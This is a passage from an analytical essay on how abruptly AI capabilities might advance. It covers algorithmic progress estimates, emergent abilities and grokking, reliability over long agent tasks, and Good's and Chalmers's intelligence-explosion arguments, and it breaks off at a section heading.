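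Size alone is a poor explanation, at least for AI. Tripling both a language model's size and its training data takes nine times the compute, which is about eighteen months of growth when compute grows 4.5 times a year. If tripling the size of a mind were enough to get from a chimpanzee to a scientist, AI should have made several such leaps by now, but Epoch's index shows none. The difference between chimpanzees and humans must lie largely in the brain's design, or in something that a better brain made possible.

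Yudkowsky favours the design. *New report*, his outline of a 2013 paper on the returns to investment in intelligence, suggests that better software accounts for most of the difference between modern humans and Australopithecus, an early relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. But the outline also considers a rival explanation, that our ancestors made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge.

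The timing supports this rival explanation. People have had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and modern science a few centuries old. A change in the brain can't explain why either began when it did, but the slow growth of shared knowledge could.

A simple model shows how a small biological change could lead to a large increase in accumulated knowledge. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share r of everything it knows. The total then levels off at 1/(1 − r) units, the same formula that gave the neutron count in Fermi's pile. That is two units if half of the knowledge survives each generation, ten if 90% survives, and a hundred if 99% does. If nothing is lost, the total grows without limit. A species that became slightly better at teaching and learning could therefore achieve far more,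 even if no individual was any more inventive.

Language models already train on a large share of what people have written, so they don't have to go through this change. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the evolutionary argument for a related reason. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because evolution passes on only genes. Humans escaped this limit through culture. AI developers never faced it, since they can copy whatever a model learns and train the next model on its output.

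This is a strong objection to expecting today's systems to repeat the human leap. It is weaker against a new design, because a machine that had whatever language models lack could start with humanity's accumulated knowledge. Such a machine would skip the thousands of years people spent building that knowledge, so it would emerge more abruptly than we did.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a fuller version of Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't selecting for science. He argues that simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science and culture, but there was little selection pressure for them. Once those abilities began to affect survival, selection favoured them and progress was fast. By contrast, he expects AI developers to make such changes early.

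A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that such changes almost certainly existed, because evolution eventually found them. For AI, it matters whether human designers would overlook a simple, powerful change, and the record of AI research is long enough to check this.

### Architecture or accumulated content

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the general design by which a mind learns and reasons, mattered most, so a small team with the right architecture could overtake everyone else. Hanson put more weight on content, meaning accumulated facts, skills and specialised tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*,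 he describes intelligence as many tools that are each only partly general. If he is right, one discovery can't supply them all, and many companies will improve them gradually.

One of their examples was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand as formal statements. Hanson thought the project was promising. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little, and that researchers overrated architecture. Yudkowsky thought it was much better to find the principles that generate knowledge than to enter the knowledge by hand. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Cyc's owners now claim that it contains 25 million statements, but it has not become a general intelligence.

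Large language models partly support both men. They learn facts about the world without anyone entering them by hand, and they use much the same architecture for poetry and programming. But they need an enormous amount of human writing, and Hanson was right that a machine can do little until it knows a lot.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that the Google subsidiary DeepMind announced in October 2017, renewed the debate. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from games between human experts. The new one started with only the rules of Go, played against itself, and reached a superhuman level in three days. It was also simpler, using one neural network to choose moves and judge positions instead of two separate ones.

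Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. Players had built up knowledge of Go for centuries, and the program did better without it. According to him, programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human player in two years. They improved through a better, simpler architecture, without any machine redesigning itself. He admitted that Go is a closed system, which lets a program learn by playing itself.

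Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more powerful tool of a familiar kind. Computers could already sort lists better than people, and simple statistical methods predicted better than people on many problems. Real systems combine many such tools, and managing the combinations takes most of the effort. In *How different AGI software*, an earlier response to progress in Go, he accepted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference but said most value comes from many small ones.

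I think the restriction to Go matters more than Yudkowsky allowed.

Go has exact rules, a board that a program can simulate perfectly and a clear winner in every game, so a program can produce as much experience as its chips can handle. No comparable simulator exists for running a company or doing biology. In the nine years since AlphaGo Zero, the most general AI systems have started from human writing, and self-generated practice has helped most where a computer can check the answers. Its success is good evidence that accumulated human skill can be much less valuable than it looks, but only where a machine can easily get a lot of practice.

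### Ideas that changed the field

AlexNet is the usual example of a sudden breakthrough in AI. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, it cut the best error rate to 16.4%, from 28.2% in 2010 and about 25.8% in 2011. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured the jump in three ways, because it is unclear how to extend such a short trend.

| Measure | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Size of the jump |
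|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Number of times the error halved | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| Rise in 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

All three results fall below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The earlier trend is based on only two contests, so an unusually good or bad year in 2011 would change all three.

AlexNet also doesn't fit the theory because the idea came before the hardware. Its design, the convolutional network, went back at least to LeNet in 1998, but enough labelled photographs and cheap computing power became available only later. The team trained it on two gaming cards, which had been on sale before anyone used them this way. There was therefore a small overhang, but programs still took three more years to match a trained person.

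The transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers introduced in 2017, fits the theory better. The leading earlier design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has to read a text one word at a time because it carries a running summary forward, and this leaves much of a modern chip idle. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once during training, so it can use thousands of processing units together.

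Much of the necessary hardware already existed. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on a type of chip that Nvidia had launched in 2017, using more than 10,000 times as much compute as Google had used to train the original transformer. A company with enough money and confidence could perhaps have built something similar a year or two earlier. But developers first built smaller models, saw them improve and then paid for larger ones, which spread the gains over several years. They might move faster after the next such idea, since they now own far more chips and routinely spend heavily on training.

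OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models came from another simple change, using reinforcement learning to train longer chains of reasoning, and the chips to run them were already in use. By one estimate, the gain was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute, though the models cost much more to run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Such quick imitation supports the claim that little work remains once an idea is known. It also makes it less likely that one team would keep a lasting lead.

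### How much came from a few ideas

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, not counting improvements in chips. This reduction could have come from hundreds of small improvements or from a few big ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

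They first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, multiplied to a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated to the compute that developers used in 2023 and got the following breakdown.

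| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together these give a saving of about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The second row is also an example of an overlooked change. In 2020 an OpenAI team recommended making models larger without increasing the training data in proportion. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that the two should grow together. The field apparently missed this simple improvement for two years, despite strong incentives to find it. But the loss was modest. The compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so a 3.7-fold saving is equivalent to about eleven months of growth.

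Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage at 2017 levels of compute was about 77-fold, or three years of growth by the same conversion. If nobody had discovered it until 2023, the advantage would have equaled four to five years of growth, depending on whether developers also knew the better balance of model size and training data. Six years of extra hardware would therefore have added only one or two years to the jump. On these estimates, an overhang enlarges the effect of a good idea, but not nearly enough to turn a useful tool into a superhuman machine.

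The results also imply that smooth improvement is weak evidence that many small ideas drive AI. If developers had adopted the transformer and then only built larger ones, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs would still have grown every year. A statistician would have recorded steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had contributed a new idea since the transformer.

These conclusions rest on very small models, none with more than 29 million adjustable weights. Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates its results across a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute, and that the effect of scale may be different at larger scales. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on transformers.

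Better data may matter more than either design change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. Newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, less than the two factors multiplied.

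Hanson could cite this as evidence that content matters more than architecture. However, the comparison starts in 2019, when the transformer was already standard, so it leaves out the largest known change in architecture. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones. They think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit their small experiments couldn't measure.

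### What scaling leaves of the theory

The success of large language models is stronger evidence against the second premise than the first. These systems became steadily more general as developers added compute and data, even though the developers hadn't found a complete theory of intelligence. The first premise has held up better because a fairly simple design turned out to handle an enormous variety of tasks. Yudkowsky has said he was surprised by how little architectural complexity this took.

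Hardware has mostly been a constraint. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres because their methods needed more compute than they had. Good ideas have often depended on compute too. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. A group with a few gaming graphics cards could therefore discover an idea as important as the transformer without recognising its value.

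Byrnes answers that none of this applies to a method that learns as efficiently as a brain. It would need little data and compute, so a small group could test it quickly. Data centres built for language models would then add to the overhang, because anyone who controlled one could run a huge number of copies of the new algorithm.

He also finds support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, add up to perhaps a tenfold improvement. If researchers usually get close to the limit of a new method soon after finding it, they should do so again after the next big idea.

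Byrnes's own example only partly supports this claim. Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a recent program called nanochat does it for $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips and 8 to better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, that is a hundredfold improvement over seven years. He would reply that a brain-like system wouldn't depend on curated text, which removes the factor of 8 for better data. The remaining 12.5-fold gain is still substantial for a method whose main idea was already public.

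The theory's greatest weakness is that it gives researchers nothing to measure before the discovery. Fermi could measure how close a chain reaction was to its threshold, but nobody can tell how close researchers are to an idea they don't have. Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away but admits that nobody really knows.

He does make one prediction that events could refute, which is that language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, whatever training or software developers add. METR's time horizon has since risen from a few hours at most to 16 hours or more. That is still far short of running a company for years, but it is progress along the path he said would end in failure. If progress stalled for a long time while compute kept growing, and language models still couldn't manage such projects, his claim that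 an idea is missing would be much more credible.

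## Thresholds in learning and in long tasks

Abrupt change can also come from the learning process. As a developer makes a model larger or trains it for longer, something inside the model changes gradually, and then an ability appears over a short range of sizes or training steps. Researchers have analyzed several such cases in detail, so there is more to measure here than in the search for a missing idea.

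### Emergent abilities and how to score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots scores on eight tests against the compute used to train each model. On every plot, the score stayed near random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rose steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps, the basis of later reasoning models, beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10^23 operations.

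One of the eight tests shows how a lack of improvement in larger models can mislead researchers. The model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same kind of design and about eight times the compute.

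*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and p rises smoothly as models grow. If errors are independent, a test that accepts only a perfect answer of L tokens gives an average score of p^L. The table shows the result for five-digit answers.

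| Chance that each digit is right | Wrong digits per answer, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs. A small test makes the climb look more sudden. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time gets about one five-digit answer in 3,000 entirely right, so it will probably score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

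Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, progress became smooth, and when they added questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. One was exact match, and the other gave full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model ranked the right option first and nothing otherwise.

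Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. On six tests, they found that models gave the correct answer a higher probability long before their scores rose. They thought scoring was at most a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that objection for LaMDA by scoring the probability it gave to each option, which made the jumps disappear.

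The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly on one metric and gradually on another. Forecasters need both metrics. A metric that gives credit only for fully correct answers better reflects how useful the ability is, since an accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit. Gains on a metric that gives partial credit can indicate that the stricter score is about to rise.

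All these models are now long out of date, and the argument has moved on to jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text, and it still appeared with continuous metrics.

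Loss falls with model size N roughly as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no model can remove. A model reaches a threshold loss η when its size is N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). If α is 0.34, the value that DeepMind's Chinchilla team found, halving the gap η − L∞ takes a model almost eight times as large, so a small error in estimating the threshold can make the predicted size very wrong.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models trained on artificial sequences. Larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume a sequence they had seen earlier in the same input, but models of nearly all sizes learned this at about the same loss.

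Some tasks also require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer with too few layers can't solve, regardless of how the task is scored. This is a real threshold, but it probably matters less for today's systems because reasoning models write out intermediate results and read them back in, which sends the problem through the same layers many times.

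Luck can also produce a jump. A number called the seed determines the random values that a network's weights have before training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many copies of small models that differed only in their seeds, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the copies did either well or badly, with few in between. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump, even if the share of successful copies rises gradually with size. Developers could easily be misled in this way, because they rarely train their largest models more than once.

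### What happens inside during grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each network saw part of the table of answers and had to predict the rest. One network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do as well on the examples it hadn't seen. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

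Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The calculation has three stages:

- The network represents each number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πka/113. It does this for five different values of k.
- It combines the points for a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which in effect adds the two angles.
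- It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score is highest when a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the right answer wins once the network has added up the scores for all five values of k.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure its strength throughout training. The network first memorised its examples. The circular method then grew stronger over thousands of further rounds, but accuracy on new questions hardly changed because the memorised answers interfered. Training also constantly pushed the weights to stay small, which eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new questions then rose abruptly, even though the method had developed gradually.

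Anyone who knew to look for the circular method would have had plenty of warning. But the researchers found it by studying a network that had already succeeded, so they couldn't have used it to predict the first case.

Grokking depends on showing a network the same examples repeatedly, whereas language models see most of their training text only once or a few times. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found a related pattern in networks that saw each example once. At first they did badly on both examples they had seen and new ones, and they gradually acquired internal features that had no visible effect on the score. Then they suddenly mastered the whole task.

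### Induction heads

Language models go through at least one abrupt change of this kind, when induction heads form. A transformer contains many attention heads, and each one controls which earlier tokens the model draws on at a given point. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and now says "Marie" again, the head finds the token that followed "Marie" last time and copies it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, which labels each token with the one before it.

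In a 2022 paper, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how these heads form. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it learns from the preceding text. This gap widened sharply early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as induction heads formed. Single-layer models, which can't form the pair of heads, didn't show the change. Their experiments confirmed that the heads caused the change in small models, but for large models the evidence was mostly that the two happened together.

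Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at the timing more closely in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used the public Pythia models, with ten copies at each of five sizes and 154 versions saved during each training run. In one test, the text counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, and the model has to continue with 9. All copies of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but copies of the same size could learn it at very different times.

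Within a single copy, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved version and the next, just as the previous-token and copying heads formed. The researchers then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump and imposed them on the version just before it. This recovered most of the ability, so the earlier version had performed worse because it lacked these heads.

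Baherwani and colleagues also built an artificial task that suggests why such learning is abrupt. The network receives 16 cells containing zeros and ones. Each output depends on three particular cells and is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones. There are 560 ways to choose three cells out of 16, and a network that has found two of the right three still does no better than chance, so it gets almost no reward for partial progress. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the network found the cells for another output. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right cells, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

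If one part of a mechanism forms before the others, it can serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired induction, typically 975 training steps in advance, or about 15% of the run. But in an artificial language where the previous-token head is useful in itself, this sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had blocked from acquiring induction. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

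Howe claims this only for small models and for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand. Nobody has found the mechanism behind planning a research project or running a business, so researchers can't yet use the method to get early warning of the abilities that would matter most in a takeoff.

### Skills as separate units and as a network

A model's total loss falls smoothly even if it acquires individual skills abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explained this by treating knowledge as a long list of separate skills, called quanta. In this model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Some skills are useful in almost every sentence and others hardly ever, and how often they are used falls along the list as a power law.

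Suppose that the kth skill on the list removes an amount of loss proportional to 1/k². A network with the first ten skills has about 6% of the removable loss left. With 100 skills it has 0.6% left, and with 1,000 it has 0.06%. The total falls along a smooth curve. The thousandth skill removes less than a millionth of the original loss, which is too little to notice in the total, but a network that learns it will go from failing to passing a test that depends on it.

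The account fits artificial tasks well, but Michaud and colleagues call their evidence from real language models tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the account correctly predicts how loss falls as models grow but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with more training. A rival account, in which learning one skill sets off the next, predicts the effect of training somewhat better but is also incomplete.

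A broad jump in ability requires connected skills, because separate skills would produce only a steady series of small surprises. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) proposes that "emergence" is most meaningful when several tasks improve at once because the model has learned a structure they share. In its experiments, transformers learned an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties could go with which objects. Once a model had learned these structures, its performance on several narrower tasks began to improve suddenly. The paper compares this to percolation, in which scattered links join into one large network.

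The simplest case of percolation is a large set of points with links added at random. If each point has c links on average, the share S of points in the largest cluster satisfies S = 1 − e^(−cS).

| Average links per point | Share of points in the largest cluster | Average size of a point's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost none | 2 |
| 0.9 | almost none | 10 |
| 0.99 | almost none | 100 |
| 1.1 | 18% | – |
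| 1.5 | 58% | – |
| 2 | 80% | – |

Suppose each point is a fact that a model can use only if it connects to most of the others. Even if links accumulate steadily, the facts are nearly useless until the average number of links per point, c, passes one, and most become usable soon afterward. Growing clusters would give warning of this change, because below the threshold the average cluster has 1/(1 − c) points, which rises sharply as c approaches one. The same formula gave the neutron count in Fermi's pile.

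A leap in general ability might look like this, since many tasks would improve together. But the evidence so far comes from a toy language. Nobody knows how to count the links in a large language model, or whether its knowledge is still in scattered clusters. Models that already answer questions across most academic subjects are probably well past any single threshold of this kind.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

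Long tasks can produce a threshold without any new skill. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and steps are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability p^n. It has a 50% chance of completing a task that is ln 0.5 / ln p steps long.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
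| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

When accuracy on single steps improves from 99% to 99.9%, the success rate on 500-step projects rises from under 1% to 61%. A researcher who tests only single steps may see the small improvement and conclude that progress has nearly stopped.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that an agent can complete, so a steady decline in errors makes that length grow exponentially. The success rate on a project of fixed length can still change quickly. If the error rate per step halves every four months, which is about how long METR's time horizon has recently taken to double, success on a 1,000-step project can rise from 0.7% to 54% in a year.

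Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, told it which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, with 32 billion weights, had the wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

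The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was on the 100th turn, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Language models learn to continue a text in the style in which it began, so they are likely to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Earlier mistakes didn't affect reasoning models.

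The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did 432. If steps were independent, those last two results would imply per-step reliabilities of 99.990% and 99.948%, so a difference of about 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

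### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this arithmetic to METR's data, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its time horizon is a half-life. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. It would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute.

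This simple rule fits METR's results roughly but not exactly. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. In METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. People depart from the rule much further. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and over 20% succeeded at twelve-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would give only 0.4% at twelve hours. (Ord's paper puts this at 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.)

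In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and declines during the task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for a 50% horizon of one hour.

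| Value of k | 80% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 19 minutes | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 9 minutes | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 3 minutes | 22% |

With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about three seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer. We therefore can't tell from the data how far current agents are from the reliability that much useful work requires.

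If an agent's failure rate declined during a long project, an agent that got through the first hours would be increasingly likely to finish. But an apparent decline may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per minute on half the tasks and at 10% per minute on the other half. It succeeds at 63% of ten-minute tasks overall, so a single constant failure rate would predict 39% for twenty-minute tasks. The actual figure is 47%, which looks like a declining failure rate even though the rate is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

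Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual horizon curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures them. Repeated attempts at the same task can help test for this. If the failure rate within each task is constant, the chance that two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that a single attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If the first chance is higher, doubling the task's length lowers the chance of success more than repeating the task does, which suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

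Zhao found no clear sign of a declining rate for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in the earlier of two data releases, the rate appeared to rise. In the later release, the results depended on how METR had estimated the human times. The analysis assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder in other ways, the rate could seem to rise even if it is constant within each task.

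Repeated attempts at the same task also give the clearest evidence that failures aren't independent. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Success therefore depends largely on whether the agent can do that particular task. If it lacks a skill the task needs, a small improvement in general reliability won't help.

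### From single skills to general ability

The evidence for thresholds in single skills is strong, but many such thresholds can add up to smooth progress overall. If general ability consisted of 1,000 skills, and models acquired each one abruptly at a random time over ten years, about eight skills would arrive every month, usually between two and fourteen, and the total would grow steadily. Epoch's capability index looks much more like this than like a single leap.

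The timing of these thresholds also limits their effect on the outside world. Grokking and the formation of induction heads are abrupt within one training run, but developers usually release a model only after the run ends, by which time it has passed any thresholds. Induction heads form so early in training that every large language model on the market has them, so users never saw models acquire this ability.

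For general ability to jump between one model and the next, many skills would have to cross their thresholds together, or the new model would have to gain one skill on which the others depend. The ability to notice and repair mistakes is a good candidate. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors is as reliable as one that gets 99.9% right, so it can complete tasks ten times as long as it could without repairs. If it repaired 99 out of 100, it could complete tasks a hundred times as long. It would improve at nearly every kind of long task at once, even if it got no better at the individual steps.

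METR has already seen progress of this sort. Its researchers read through failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while older ones often repeated an action that hadn't worked. The improvement accompanied rapid growth in time horizons, but nobody has yet reported a hundredfold jump from one model to the next. Repairing mistakes takes many skills, since an agent needs different knowledge to spot a bug in a program than to spot a flaw in a contract.

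People can also use an unreliable agent under supervision long before it can work alone. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing 693 steps without a mistake. If somebody checks its work every 69 steps and has it redo any stretch that contains a mistake, it gets each stretch right about half the time and finishes all ten after about twenty attempts.

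Compounding reliability is therefore a poor explanation for sudden emergence in Garfinkel's sense, because useful systems would come first. It better explains a rapid change in how much supervision those systems need. Before such a change, researchers could measure a falling error rate per step. The forecast would be wrong if that rate kept falling while agents still couldn't complete longer projects.

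## AI that improves AI: the argument and its growth equation

In the theories based on steady growth, missing ideas and thresholds in learning, people do the AI research. If machines did it instead, every improvement would make them better researchers, which could lead to further improvements. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion have this process in mind. I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, and economists have since expressed it as an equation containing a number that researchers can try to measure.

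### Good's argument

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first computers, tried to explain why machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things sometimes have descendants more complex than they are. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his answer that machines able to build machines have a critical size. Machines below that size produce simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", because each machine can produce others more complex than itself. Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely enough to calculate the critical size.

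Good made a similar argument about intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage, which has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

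The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. A machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to improve much on itself. Ord points out that Good also assumes the process can repeat, with each machine building the next. Even repetition isn't enough if the gains shrink quickly. If the first machine builds one that is 10% better, the second builds one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving forever, ability levels off about 21% above where it started.

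Good didn't say how long each step would take, either. Tenfold gains thirty years apart would be slower than the ordinary progress of computers. His argument also starts with a machine already far beyond people, so it concerns only the explosive growth after that point.

The philosopher David Chalmers filled in some of these gaps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguished AI at the human level from AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then gave three premises:

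- Human-level AI will exist before long, by which he meant within centuries.
- If human-level AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, by which he meant within decades.
- If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.

Each premise allows for exceptions such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers supported the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method, because parents can't improve the process of reproduction to get a more intelligent child. If people reach human-level AI by writing and training programs, they can probably improve those programs further.

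Chalmers supported the third premise with a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more capable than its designer would then produce a successor about 10% more capable than itself, and the gains wouldn't shrink. Most of the dispute is about this thesis. His conclusion is weaker than many people assume, since an advance that takes decades would satisfy it.

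### Objections and replies

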